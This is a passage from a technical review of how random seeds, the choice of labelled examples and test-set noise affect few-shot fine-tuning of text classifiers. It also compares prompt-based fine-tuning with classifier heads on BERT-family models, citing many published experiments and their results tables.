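Researchers have since found seed variance in much larger models that generate text. They usually adapt these models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on ordinary instruction data with five seeds each and measured how often the models complied with 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, compliance ranged from 73% to 82% across seeds, though some of that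 range may come from randomness in generating the answers. Fine-tuning made the models less safe in every case, so the direction of the effect did not depend on the seed.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a model with about 35 billion weights to reason in Greek, using about 59,000 examples. Three runs that differed only in the seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on their Greek benchmark. As in the experiments of Dodge and colleagues, the seed set both the starting values of newly added weights and the order of the data. This 7.7-point range was larger than any difference they had measured between datasets or training recipes, so they withdrew five conclusions.

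Kirouane and Petrocheilos note that two similar scores and one much lower one look more like an occasional failure than an even scatter. The failure was milder than in BERT, since a score of 68.7 is far above chance. Part of the failure was in formatting, as the weak run left out the requested answer line in 41% of cases, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. The language of the reasoning was the same in all three runs.

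Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, 4.4 points with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. They calculate that if the standard deviation is 4.4 points, reliably detecting their largest effect of 6.3 points would take about 11 runs per recipe, which they could not afford. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which refits instruction-tuned models with three seeds to study their biases, also notes that comparisons across seeds are rare for large models because of the cost. These studies of larger models therefore have nothing like the grids of hundreds of runs that made BERT's failures easy to see.

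## Experiments that change which examples are labelled

Researchers have to draw new examples and train again to measure sampling variance, because repeated runs on the same 32 reviews can't show whether a different 32 would have produced a better classifier.

### Why a small sample misleads

A small sample contains many accidental patterns. Suppose we record 1,000 yes/no features of each text, such as whether it contains a comma or the word "but". Each feature is present half the time, independently of the other features and of the label, so none of them is useful for classification.

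Now draw 16 positive and 16 negative reviews, and let X₊ and X₋ be the numbers that have a given feature. Its frequency differs by 50 points or more between the classes when X₊ and X₋ are at least 8 apart. The quantity X₊ + (16 − X₋) behaves like the number of heads in 32 coin tosses, so the probability is

P(|X₊ − X₋| ≥ 8) = 2 · Σ C(32, k) / 2³² ≈ 0.0070, with k running from 24 to 32

About 7 of the 1,000 useless features will therefore look strongly informative. One might appear in 12 positive reviews and 4 negative ones. A classifier using that feature alone would get 75% of the training examples right and 50% of new ones.

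| | 16 examples per class | 1,000 examples per class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation of a chance difference | 17.7 points | 2.2 points |
| Features that differ by 50 points or more | about 7 | practically none |
| Features that differ by 40 points or more | about 20 | practically none |
| Typical largest difference among the 1,000 | about 60 points | about 8 points |

These accidents make a genuine clue hard to pick out. A word that occurs in 70% of positive reviews and 30% of negative ones would stand out with 1,000 examples per class, but with 16 per class, about 20 meaningless features would look at least as predictive.

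A flexible model can fit any of them. Even a classifier with one weight per feature can reproduce any labelling of the 32 reviews, because 32 equations in 1,000 unknowns almost always have a solution. Scaling up the weights then brings the training loss arbitrarily close to zero. A low loss therefore doesn't show that the model has learned the genuine clue. A second sample would have about seven misleading features of its own, most likely none of them shared with the first sample, and a model that relied on them would make different mistakes.

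Real features are not independent or equally common, and a pretrained model does not start fine-tuning equally likely to rely on commas and words of praise. The calculation gives the amount of misleading evidence in a small sample, but experiments are needed to measure how much of it a model learns.

### New examples with the same seed

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Few-Shot Crosslingual Transfer*, compared how much accuracy varies with the random seed and with the choice of examples. They fine-tuned multilingual BERT on plentiful English data and then trained it further on one example per class in another language. Across 40 seeds with the same examples, accuracy varied by only one or two points. When they kept the seed and tried 40 sets of examples, the best and worst sets were about 6 points apart on German product reviews and about 10 points apart on Spanish news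 articles.

This is the cleanest separation available, but it probably understates how much the seed matters in ordinary few-shot fine-tuning. The model had already learned the task in English, so it had no untrained head for the seed to initialise. Each training step also seems to have used the whole sample, so the order of the examples would not have mattered. That would leave little for the seed to change except dropout.

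Zhao and colleagues then used the 40 sets with up to eight examples per class. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation across the sets for a few of their tasks.

| Task | Before any examples in the new language | 1 per class | 8 per class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News topics, Russian | 72.3 | 77.4 ± 4.3 | 81.9 ± 1.2 |
| News topics, Spanish | 81.9 | 84.0 ± 2.4 | 88.5 ± 1.9 |
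| Product reviews, German | 49.6 | 51.5 ± 1.6 | 53.3 ± 0.6 |
| Entailment, German | 70.3 | 70.6 ± 0.4 | 70.7 ± 0.5 |

More examples usually narrowed the spread. The small spread in the entailment row is less encouraging, because the new examples hardly changed the model, so which ones it got made little difference.

### Dividing the spread among four causes

Zhao and colleagues tried many seeds on one sample and many samples with one seed, so another sample or seed might have given a different answer. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova tried to avoid this problem in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* by repeating the comparison under many conditions. They fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, smaller versions of the two models, with a new head and 1,000 labelled examples, keeping a fifth of the examples for validation.

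The experiments covered four factors: which examples have labels (label selection), how the dataset is divided into training, validation and test parts (data split), the order of the training data, and the starting weights (initialisation).

1. Fix the other factors, train with 10 different selections of labelled examples, and take the standard deviation of the 10 scores.
2. Repeat this for 100 settings of the other factors. The average of the 100 standard deviations is the contributed deviation.
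3. Average the scores within each group of 10, and take the standard deviation of these 100 averages. This is the mitigated deviation, which stands for the effect of everything except label selection.
4. Vary all the factors together in another 1,000 runs to get the overall deviation.

The importance score is then

importance = (contributed deviation − mitigated deviation) / overall deviation

For BERT on SST-2, the score for label selection is (0.927 − 0.453) / 0.970 = 0.49. A score above zero means the factor contributes more deviation than all the others together. The table gives the scores for BERT, then RoBERTa. The task is to classify news articles by topic in AG News, requests to a voice assistant in SNIPS, and encyclopedia entries in DB-Pedia.

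| Dataset (classes) | Label selection | Data split | Data order | Initialisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 (2) | 0.49 / 0.40 | 0.59 / 0.48 | 0.45 / 0.46 | 0.33 / 0.34 |
| CoLA (2) | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.49 / 0.31 | −0.04 / 0.20 | 0.04 / 0.11 |
| MRPC (2) | 0.22 / 0.34 | 0.33 / 0.59 | 0.16 / 0.26 | 0.20 / 0.11 |
| AG News (4) | 0.16 / 0.33 | 0.63 / 0.63 | −0.11 / 0.20 | −0.17 / 0.05 |
| TREC (6) | 0.18 / 0.41 | 0.63 / 0.55 | −0.21 / 0.08 | −0.33 / 0.19 |
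| SNIPS (7) | 0.37 / 0.36 | 0.62 / 0.58 | −0.30 / −0.07 | −0.24 / 0.08 |
| DB-Pedia (14) | 0.52 / 0.41 | 0.50 / 0.41 | −0.55 / −0.19 | −0.50 / −0.15 |

Label selection and data split score above zero everywhere, with averages of 0.34 and 0.52. On the two-class tasks, order averages 0.25 and initialisation 0.19. On tasks with more classes, order averages −0.14, and initialisation averages −0.30 for BERT and 0.04 for RoBERTa.

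A positive importance score doesn't mean that a factor has a large effect of its own. If the factors' effects simply added up, at most one could score above zero, since it would have to outweigh the other three. All four do on SST-2 because much of the spread comes from particular combinations, as it did in the grid of Dodge and colleagues, where neither the head nor the order alone was much help in predicting a run's score. The importance score counts these combination effects towards whichever factor is under study, because averaging over 10 runs removes most of them from the mitigated deviation. If a run's score depended only on the exact combination, every factor would score a little above 0.6.

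The differences on SST-2 are slight in absolute terms. Changing the labelled examples produced a standard deviation of 0.93 points for BERT, and changing the order produced one of 0.85. On DB-Pedia the standard deviations were 0.31 and 0.10, so changing the examples had about three times the effect of changing the order, though both effects were small.

Longer training, rather than the number of classes, may partly explain why order and initialisation mattered less on tasks with more than two classes. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova trained for 10 passes over the data on those tasks and 5 on the two-class tasks. Mosbach and colleagues had found that longer training greatly reduces seed variance with 1,000 examples.

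Changing BERT's starting weights on CoLA gave a standard deviation of 2.5 points when the other factors were held at a single setting, but 1.1 points when averaged over 100 settings. An experiment that fixes one sample and varies the seed can therefore misestimate the seed's effect by a factor of about two.

### How much of it is the test set

The test examples changed too, which is a more serious problem for reading these scores as evidence about training examples. A new label selection also changed which 1,000 test examples the researchers used, and a new data split changed the training, validation and test sets together.

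A random test set also adds noise. If a classifier is right with probability p, its accuracy on n independent test examples has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 test examples and BERT's average scores, this is 1.10 points on AG News, 0.46 on SNIPS and 0.34 on DB-Pedia (treating F1 as accuracy, which is reasonable when the classes are of similar size). The overall standard deviations in the experiment were 1.24, 0.49 and 0.36. The changing test set alone could therefore produce nearly all the spread on SNIPS and DB-Pedia, where the choice of training examples may have had almost no effect.

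Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, had found the same thing. They fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 and RTE, varying one source of randomness at a time, 200 times each. To vary the data, they drew a training set with replacement and tested on examples left out of it. This caused more variance than any other source, and usually more than twice as much as the starting weights. But the formula above predicted the spread well, so they attributed the spread mainly to the limited size of the test set.

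Both experiments used far more than 32 training examples. A test set adds the same noise regardless of training set size, so with few enough training examples, the choice of examples should matter more than the test set. Zhao and colleagues saw a 10-point range when they changed four Spanish examples and nothing else, which fits this.

### Choosing examples instead of drawing them

Pecher, Srba and colleagues (2024) found in *Automatic Combination of Sample Selection Strategies for Few-Shot Learning* that choosing examples carefully mostly doesn't improve fine-tuning. They compared 23 ways of choosing five examples for each of five classes. With methods that update a model's weights, including few-shot fine-tuning, careful choice raised accuracy by 0.5 points on average, and most strategies did no better than choosing at random. The average gain was 1.5 points with in-context learning, where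 a large language model reads the solved examples as part of its input and its weights stay the same.

This result can be consistent with the high importance of label selection in the other experiment, because the importance score compares spreads while the selection study compares averages. Results could vary widely between random samples even if no known rule can pick out the good samples in advance. The selection study also averaged over 600 small tasks, which hides the effect of any single draw, and it always gave each class exactly five examples.

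The models also differed. In the selection study, the weight-updating methods first learned from related datasets and then adapted to the new task, so they had less to learn from the new examples. In the importance study, the head had to learn everything from about 800 training examples, and part of the measured effect probably came from the changing test set. Fine-tuning is also not always less sensitive to the choice of examples than in-context learning. With one example per class, a combined selection strategy beat random choice by up to 7 points for the weight-updating methods and up to 4 for in-context learning. Beyond 30 to 40 examples per class, careful selection did not help the weight-updating methods.

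*Cold-Start Data Selection for Few-shot Language Model Fine-tuning* (2022) reports much larger effects in a setting closer to ordinary few-shot fine-tuning, with RoBERTa-base, a new head and 32 to 128 labels in total. Its method, PATRON, sorts the unlabelled texts into as many clusters as there are texts to label. From each cluster it picks a fairly typical text that the model is uncertain about, then replaces picks that are too similar to their neighbours. It measures uncertainty with a prompt, even when the final classifier has a head. The table gives average accuracy over six datasets, with ten runs on each.

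| Labels in total | Random choice | Most uncertain texts | PATRON |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 57.2 | 46.1 | 68.4 |
| 64 | 68.9 | 56.1 | 75.2 |
| 128 | 76.6 | 62.5 | 80.2 |

With 32 labels, PATRON beats random choice by 11 points, while picking the texts the model is most uncertain about does 11 points worse than random choice. On DB-Pedia, accuracy was 18.9% with the most uncertain texts and 67.1% with random choice. The paper attributes such failures partly to samples in which some classes are badly over-represented.

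Missing classes also explain part of PATRON's advantage. A random sample of 32 labelled texts from 14 equally common classes misses 14 × (13/14)³² ≈ 1.3 classes on average, and a new head can't learn a class with no examples. With 64 labels the average falls to about 0.1, and PATRON's lead over random choice on DB-Pedia falls from 18 points to 7. Studies that fix the number of examples per class rule this problem out, as Gao and colleagues do with 16 and the selection study does with five. Missing classes can't explain PATRON's 5-point lead with 32 labels on film reviews, which have only two classes.

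PATRON also had a smaller standard deviation than random choice, for example 0.9 points instead of 4.6 on AG News with 32 labels. Some of this difference probably arises because a selection rule tends to pick similar texts every time, whereas random choice draws a new sample, so the figure for random choice includes more sampling variance.

Selection also has a practical drawback, because many of the 23 strategies need labels to choose examples. The 2024 study let them pick from up to 200 labelled examples per class, and someone who had those labels would normally train on all of them.

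### How the spread falls as labels accumulate

In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) measured the spread in results from 10 labels up to whole datasets, with 100 runs of BERT-base and RoBERTa-base at each size. The spread was wide with few labels and had almost vanished once training used more than about 60% of a dataset. Part of that decline is inevitable because larger random samples overlap more. Two samples that each take 60% of a dataset share about 60% of their examples.

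They also calculated how many extra labels are needed to allow for the spread. On SST-2, the average score of fine-tuned models overtook that of general language models given only an instruction at about 350 labels. The fine-tuned models needed about 900 to be ahead even when they scored one standard deviation below their average and the general models scored one above theirs. On AG News the two figures were 40 and 60. Across their comparisons, allowing for the spread typically doubled or tripled the number of labels required.

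Recent work on images shows the same sensitivity when training sets are very small. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) fine-tuned an image model on one satellite photograph per class, and accuracy ranged from below 50% to above 80% depending on which photographs were used. According to the paper, earlier comparisons used one sample or a few, usually three, and gave no error bars, so the choice of examples could decide which method came first. *Gradient-Free Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision Models via Agentic Coding* (2026) combined three draws of five images per class with three training orders. Over the nine runs, the standard deviation of F1 was 2.1 points on aircraft and 16.9 on cars. These results don't show how much scores vary for text, but they give reason to doubt that three samples are enough.

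Of the 415 papers in the survey by Pecher and colleagues, 254 only acknowledge that randomness affects results, typically by averaging several runs. The other 161 investigate its effects or try to reduce them. The survey mainly covers methods that use at most 50 labels per class. The importance study, the most thorough decomposition so far, used 500 per class on its two-class tasks, which is well outside the few-shot range.

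### What a new sample leaves mixed together

A few-shot study that draws a new sample for each run typically changes the seed and the validation set as well. To separate the examples from the seed, it needs several seeds on each of several samples. With K seeds per sample,

variance of the sample averages = sampling variance + seed variance / K

The spread of scores within each sample gives the seed variance. Subtracting its contribution from the variance between sample averages leaves the sampling variance. The number of samples matters as much as the number of seeds. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation estimated from five samples runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured value. With 40 samples, it runs from 0.8 to 1.3 times.

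Researchers disagree about whether to redraw the examples when comparing methods. Zhao and colleagues recommend that everyone use the same published sets, so that no method wins through a lucky sample. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend varying as many sources of randomness as possible, since averaging over runs can't remove the effect of a sample they all share. If the standard deviation is 2 points across samples and 1 point across seeds, the average of five seeds on one sample is typically off by √(4 + 1/5), or about 2 points. With the same amount of training, the average of five samples with one seed each is typically off by √((4 + 1)/5), or 1 point.

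A study can follow both recommendations by drawing many samples and giving every method the same ones, which the 40 published sets in effect allow. Luck that affects two methods equally then doesn't change the difference between their scores.

Using the same test set for every run prevents test noise from being counted as sampling variance, but the result may then depend on that particular test set. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) offers a resampling method that accounts for variation in the test data, the fine-tuning seed and the pretraining seed. Most fine-tuning experiments cannot measure the effect of the pretraining seed because every run starts from the same pretrained model. If the validation set changes along with the training examples, its noise also adds to the measured sampling variance.

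Redrawing the sample, however many times, also cannot test whether a classifier works beyond the dataset, because all the samples come from it. If "not" is more common in one class throughout that dataset, nearly every large enough sample will contain the pattern, and every run can learn it. The scores will then be high and steady, but the classifier may still fail on text from elsewhere.

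## Direct comparisons of prompts and classifier heads

Nearly all the experiments so far used a classifier head. To find out what a prompt changes, researchers start from the same pretrained model and train it either with a prompt or with a classifier head, using the same number of labels. Most of these comparisons use RoBERTa-large, and they provide much stronger evidence that prompts improve accuracy than that they improve stability.

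### Sixteen examples per class

Gao and colleagues published the best-known comparison in 2020, using 16 training examples per class and validation sets of the same size. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over their five draws of the data, next to the model's score with the same hand-written prompt before any training.

| Task | Prompt, no training | Head | Prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
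| SST-2 | 83.6 | 81.4 (3.8) | 92.7 (0.9) |
| SST-5 (film reviews, five levels) | 35.0 | 43.9 (2.0) | 47.4 (2.5) |
| MR (film reviews) | 80.8 | 76.9 (5.9) | 87.0 (1.2) |
| CR (product reviews) | 79.5 | 75.8 (3.2) | 90.3 (1.0) |
| MPQA (short opinion phrases) | 67.6 | 72.0 (3.8) | 84.7 (2.2) |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 51.4 | 90.8 (1.8) | 91.2 (1.1) |
| TREC | 32.0 | 88.8 (2.1) | 84.8 (5.1) |
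| CoLA (Matthews correlation) | 2.0 | 33.9 (14.3) | 9.3 (7.3) |
| MNLI, familiar genres | 50.8 | 45.8 (6.4) | 68.3 (2.3) |
| MNLI, new genres | 51.7 | 47.8 (6.8) | 70.5 (1.9) |
| SNLI | 49.5 | 48.4 (4.8) | 77.2 (3.7) |
| QNLI | 50.8 | 60.2 (6.5) | 64.5 (4.2) |
| RTE | 51.3 | 54.4 (3.9) | 69.1 (3.6) |
| MRPC (F1) | 61.9 | 76.6 (2.5) | 74.5 (5.3) |
| QQP (F1) | 49.7 | 60.7 (4.3) | 65.5 (5.3) |
| STS-B (correlation) | −3.2 | 53.5 (8.5) | 71.0 (7.0) |

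The prompt has the higher average on 12 of the 15 tasks, by more than 10 points on eight of them. With the full training set, a classifier head reaches 95.0% on SST-2 and 89.8% on MNLI. The prompt therefore recovers most of the accuracy that the head loses on SST-2 when it has only 32 labels, and about half of the loss on MNLI.

The prompt's average score is lower than the head's on TREC, CoLA and MRPC. Only the difference on CoLA is clearly larger than chance would produce; the other two are within 1.6 standard errors and depend on the tiny validation sets. When Gao and colleagues validated on ten times as many examples as they trained on, the prompt scored 89.3% on TREC, against 89.4% for the head, and 80.9 on MRPC, against 79.6. They suggest that the prompt does worse on CoLA because ungrammatical sentences are unlike anything in the model's pretraining text, which would make its predictions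 at the blank a poor guide to the label.

Part of the prompt's advantage exists before training. On SST-2, MR, CR, MNLI and SNLI, the untrained prompt already beats a head trained on 32 or 48 examples. On Subj, TREC and CoLA, the untrained prompt performs poorly, and training with it brings little or no gain over a head. This pattern does not hold on RTE and STS-B, where the untrained prompt is no better than guessing but the trained prompt beats the head by 15 and 18 points.

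### Whether the spread really narrows

The standard deviation falls in 12 of the 16 rows and rises in SST-5, TREC, MRPC and QQP. Five draws give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, though. If the two methods had the same true spread, and scores followed a normal distribution, one estimate would still be at least 3.1 times the other in 5% of comparisons. (This is the F test, whose threshold for two groups of five is a variance ratio of 9.6. It is a rough guide here because it assumes independent draws, and the two methods may have shared their five splits.)

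Four rows pass that threshold: MR (a ratio of 4.9), SST-2 (4.2), MNLI on new genres (3.6) and CR (3.2). The other MNLI row, which comes from the same training task, reaches only 2.8. Very few tasks are therefore conclusive on their own.

Three of the four are sentiment tasks on which the prompt scores around 90%, where there is less room to vary. Going from 92% to 93% removes an eighth of the errors, while going from 80% to 81% removes a twentieth. One way to allow for this is to convert each accuracy p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which turns a small standard deviation s into roughly

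s / (p(1 − p))

For SST-2, this gives 0.038 / (0.814 × 0.186) = 0.25 for the head and 0.009 / (0.927 × 0.073) = 0.13 for the prompt, so the head-to-prompt ratio drops from 4.2 to 1.9. It drops to 1.5 on CR and to 3.0 on MNLI's new genres. Only MR, at 3.1, is still at the threshold.

Scores near chance can hide a difference in the other direction, as they did for failed runs of BERT on RTE. The classifier head averages only 54.4% on RTE here, so its spread is already small and a prompt can't narrow it much.

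Pooling the 15 tasks, with MNLI counted once, gives a somewhat firmer answer. The standard deviation with a classifier head is on average about 1.5 times that with a prompt (geometric mean, 95% interval about 1.0 to 2.2). This is decent evidence that prompts reduce the variation modestly, but poor evidence for a dramatic reduction. Because each draw changed several sources of randomness at once, the comparison also can't show which source has less effect when a prompt is used.

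For someone with one set of labels, prompting's higher average may matter more than how much results vary. On SNLI, a prompted result two standard deviations below average (69.8%) is still well above a classifier head's result two standard deviations above its own average (58.0%).

### Solved examples, searched prompts and ensembles

Gao and colleagues' full method, LM-BFF, adds an automatic prompt search and solved examples, called demonstrations, to the plain prompt. Each demonstration has the label word already in the blank. At every training step, LM-BFF draws new demonstrations from the half of each class's examples that most resemble the input. At test time, it averages the predictions over 16 sets of demonstrations.

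Demonstrations raised the average in 12 of the 16 rows and narrowed the spread in 13. On SNLI the score went from 77.2 (3.7) to 79.7 (1.5), and on MRPC from 74.5 (5.3) to 77.8 (2.0). The spread narrowed more consistently than it did when a prompt replaced the classifier head, but averaging 16 predictions would make almost any classifier more stable, so some of the narrowing probably has little to do with the solved examples themselves. Choosing similar examples mattered on MRPC, where random ones lowered the score to 70.9.

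To search for templates, Gao and colleagues gave training sentences and their correct label words to T5, a Google model that fills gaps with text of any length, and used it to generate the words around the label. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa with each candidate template and kept the one with the best validation score. One template for SST-2 was "A ____ one." To find label words, they listed the words to which RoBERTa gave the highest probability at the blank for each class and kept the combinations that classified the training examples best without fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa with each of these combinations and again chose the one with the best validation score.

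Searched templates mostly matched the hand-written ones and did better on TREC (88.2% against 84.8%) and RTE (73.9% against 69.1%), where a good wording is hard to guess. Searched label words were less reliable, and some were odd, such as "Hi" for entailment on SNLI. Prompting with searched templates and demonstrations together scored 11 points higher on average than the classifier head, which still had the higher average only on CoLA (33.9 against 21.8).

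Gao and colleagues also tested an ensemble of the hand-written prompts from PET, Schick and Schütze's method, without PET's unlabelled text. On MNLI, averaging models trained with four PET prompts gave 71.9%, compared with 68.3% for a single prompt, and narrowed the spread from 2.3 to 1.5 points. On RTE, five PET prompts gave 69.2%, almost the same as the single prompt's 69.1%, and did not narrow the spread. Twenty searched templates did slightly better than PET's prompts on MNLI (72.7%) and clearly better on RTE (73.1%).

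### How many labels a prompt is worth

Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, measured the advantage of prompts as a number of labelled examples, because a gain of 11 points is hard to compare with the cost of labelling more text. They trained RoBERTa-large with a classifier head and, separately, with prompts on MNLI and on tasks from SuperGLUE. Training sets ranged from 10 examples to the full set, with four runs at each size and 1,892 runs in all. Both methods used the stabilised recipe of a low learning rate and at least 250 steps, so an under-trained head can't explain the difference.

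Let n_H(a) be the number of examples the head needs to reach accuracy a, and n_P(a) the number the prompt needs. If the head needs 400 examples to reach 70% and the prompt needs 100, the prompt is worth 300 examples at that accuracy. Le Scao and Rush average this horizontal distance over the range of accuracies that both methods reach, from a_min to a_max:

advantage = (1 / (a_max − a_min)) ∫ (n_H(a) − n_P(a)) da

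Aghajanyan, Okhonko and colleagues (2021), in *HTLM*, repeated the measurement with T5-Large, BART-Large and their own HTLM, three models that generate text as well as read it. They had pretrained HTLM on web pages with part of the HTML left in. The table shows their results alongside those for RoBERTa. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about a passage, CB is a small entailment task, and WiC involves deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

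| Task | RoBERTa-large | T5-Large | BART-Large | HTLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 3,506 ± 536 | 5,010 ± 230 | 4,020 ± 220 | 6,025 ± 440 |
| BoolQ | 752 ± 46 | 650 ± 85 | 450 ± 55 | 855 ± 205 |
| RTE | 282 ± 34 | 300 ± 65 | 305 ± 25 | 840 ± 45 |
| CB | 90 ± 2 | 150 ± 8 | 125 ± 10 | 255 ± 35 |
| WiC | −424 ± 74 | −220 ± 20 | −110 ± 45 | 45 ± 25 |

On three further tasks, the RoBERTa prompt was worth about 280 to 380 examples, with margins of ±137 to ±378. The clear exception was WiC, where the classifier head needed fewer examples than the prompt for every model except HTLM, whose prompts also contained HTML.

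The margins probably understate the uncertainty. Le Scao and Rush computed them by leaving out one head run and one prompt run at a time and taking the standard deviation of the 16 results, which share most of their data. They also used the best prompt for each task, which slightly favours prompting.

More importantly for stability, each point on the curves shows the best score from the four runs at that training size or any smaller one. If half of a method's runs fail, at least one of four will still succeed 94% of the time, so the method's curve will look much like that of one that never fails. The study therefore measures how efficiently the two methods use labels when training goes well, but provides very little evidence about how often training fails.

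As accuracy curves flatten with more training data, a small difference in accuracy corresponds to many labels. A prompt can therefore be worth thousands of examples by Le Scao and Rush's measure while raising accuracy by too little to see on a plot. For this reason, their finding that a prompt is worth 3,500 labels on MNLI need not conflict with another result of Gao and colleagues, who found that on SNLI, a very similar task, the curves for the head and for LM-BFF meet at around 256 examples per class, or 768 in total.

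### Spread across model sizes

The gains Gao and colleagues found from prompting depend on their choice of RoBERTa. When they repeated the comparison with BERT-large on four tasks, the prompt's gain shrank from 11 points to 6 on SST-2 and from 29 to 8 on SNLI. On MRPC, the prompt lowered BERT-large's score from 74.4 to 66.8.

*CLUES* (Mukherjee, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compares the spread of scores across more models. Its benchmark has five training sets at each of three sizes (10, 20 and 30 examples in total) and no validation set. The paper concludes that larger models' results vary more than smaller models' with a classifier head, but less with a prompt. The table gives the mean and standard deviation with 30 training examples.

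| Model | SST-2, head | SST-2, prompt | MNLI, head | MNLI, prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | 53.6 (5.5) | 79.4 (5.6) | 35.4 (3.2) | 42.5 (3.2) |
| BERT-large | 55.4 (2.5) | 82.7 (4.1) | 33.3 (1.4) | 45.3 (2.0) |
| RoBERTa-large | 53.2 (5.6) | 90.2 (1.8) | 34.0 (1.1) | 61.6 (3.5) |
| DeBERTa-large | 47.7 (9.0) | 88.4 (3.3) | 26.7 (11.0) | 62.9 (3.1) |

The scores in the head columns are close to guessing because the heads were trained for so few steps. Mukherjee and colleagues trained them for 20 passes over the data, with up to 32 examples per step. With 30 training examples, each pass is one step, so the heads got 20 steps in total (40 for DeBERTa, which had smaller batches), compared with the 1,000 that Gao and colleagues allowed. The prompted models took 80 steps and also had demonstrations.

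The head was also unusual. It had to mark the answer, such as "negative", in a question placed next to the text, and an answer that didn't match exactly counted as wrong. This is how RoBERTa-large could average only 38.4% on SST-2, a two-class task, with 10 examples. The standard deviation was 21.7, probably largely because some runs had not learned to mark one of the two permitted words.

Even taken at face value, the figures don't support a general claim that prompts narrow the spread. On SST-2, at all three training sizes, accuracy varied less with the prompt than with the head for RoBERTa and DeBERTa, but more for both sizes of BERT. On MNLI, RoBERTa's accuracy varied more with the prompt at every size, because with the head it stayed around 33%. Only the two BERT models differ mainly in size, and the prompt's spread was narrower for the larger one on MNLI but not consistently on SST-2.

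### The comparison repeated in 2026

In *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?*, Uddin, Farazi and colleagues (2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' comparison on 17 datasets, again with RoBERTa-large, 16 examples per class and five draws. The prompt had a higher average than the classifier head on 15 of them. On the small sentiment tasks, the gains were about as large as in 2020, with the average rising from 77.2% to 89.9% on SST-2 and from 71.9% to 87.5% on MR. The overall average rose from 84.7% to 90.5% on the 11 datasets Uddin and colleagues had used to develop their own method, and from 61.4% to 65.2% on the other six.

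The head again scored higher than the prompt on CoLA, 69.9% to 57.8%. But always giving the most common answer gets 69.1% accuracy, so the head had learned almost nothing and the prompt did worse than that baseline.

All 17 tasks classify a single text, so the rerun did not test entailment, where the 2020 gains were largest. An AI assistant wrote the prompts and revised several of them using a validation set of about a thousand examples, far more than a few-shot user would have. This might be why the prompt was ahead on TREC this time, by 84.5% to 82.5%.

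Uddin and colleagues also measured how the gap changes with the number of labelled examples on the 11 development datasets. These runs used the larger validation set, except those in the first row.

| Training labels | Head | Prompt | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 per class, small validation set | 84.7 | 90.5 | 5.8 |
| 64 | 87.8 | 91.9 | 4.1 |
| 128 | 90.7 | 92.8 | 2.2 |
| 512 | 93.2 | 93.9 | 0.6 |
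| 8,192 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 0.4 |

The prompt's advantage is nearly gone by 512 labels, roughly where Gao and colleagues saw it vanish on SNLI. On the six other datasets, most of which have five or more classes, the prompt still led by about one point at 8,192 labels. On the ten datasets with results at both 512 and 2,048 labels, the prompt led by only 0.7 points at 512, but interpolating the head's curve suggests that the head would need about 600 to 900 more labels to catch up.

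In the rerun with 512 to 8,192 labels, 4 of 264 head-based runs failed, ending within a point of the score for always guessing the most common class. None of the 264 prompted runs failed, but this difference could easily be due to chance. LoRA failed in 20 of 264 runs.

Uddin and colleagues' own method doesn't train the encoder. It feeds each text to a frozen RoBERTa-large 17 times, once plain and once in each of 16 templates, and uses a formula to compute a classifier from the resulting vectors. Rerunning the same program on the same data and hardware always gives the same answers. With 16 examples per class, the method averaged 90.0% on the development datasets, half a point below prompt-based fine-tuning and 5.3 points above the classifier head. On the six other datasets, it was 1.4 points behind prompt-based fine-tuning. Much of the benefit of prompting on these tasks therefore seems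 to be available without changing the encoder, provided that several prompts are used.

Newer encoders have had less attention. ModernBERT, released in December 2024, has a more modern design than RoBERTa and was pretrained on a larger and more varied body of text. Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025), in *It's All in The [MASK]*, fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large on the full training sets of seven tasks. The model with a classifier head averaged 84.4%, and the version that predicted a word at a blank averaged 84.7%. The second version had also been trained on 20 million examples of instructions and answers, so even this small difference may not come from the blank. The result fits the pattern of the gap closing when there are plenty of labels, but Clavié and colleagues left few-shot fine-tuning to future work.

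Their results do give a reason to expect prompts to help newer encoders more. They gave RoBERTa-large the same instruction training as ModernBERT and tested both without task-specific labels. ModernBERT averaged 47.8 over four tests and RoBERTa 26.4. If prompts work by drawing on a model's existing ability to fill in the blank, a model that is better at this should gain more from them. But the size of that gain can't be predicted from a test without labels, as the results on RTE and STS-B showed.

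### Large language models as the alternative

In 2021, a prompted encoder could compete with a far larger model. On the SST-2 task in CLUES, GPT-3 scored 91.0% with 30 solved examples in its input, and RoBERTa-large with a prompt scored 90.2%. On MNLI, GPT-3 scored 33.2%, close to chance level, while RoBERTa reached 61.6%.

Someone with 32 labels can now skip fine-tuning and give the task to a much stronger language model. On sentiment, where prompts had helped encoders so much, this often works without any labels. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025) found that a small model fine-tuned on 10 examples per class did no better than GPT-4 on sentiment, but improved on it by more than 5% on two other tasks. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) similarly found that language models without task-specific training matched or beat a fine-tuned BERT-like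 model on sentiment, while fine-tuned models outperformed most of them at recognising genre and topic, where the classes follow specific written guidelines.

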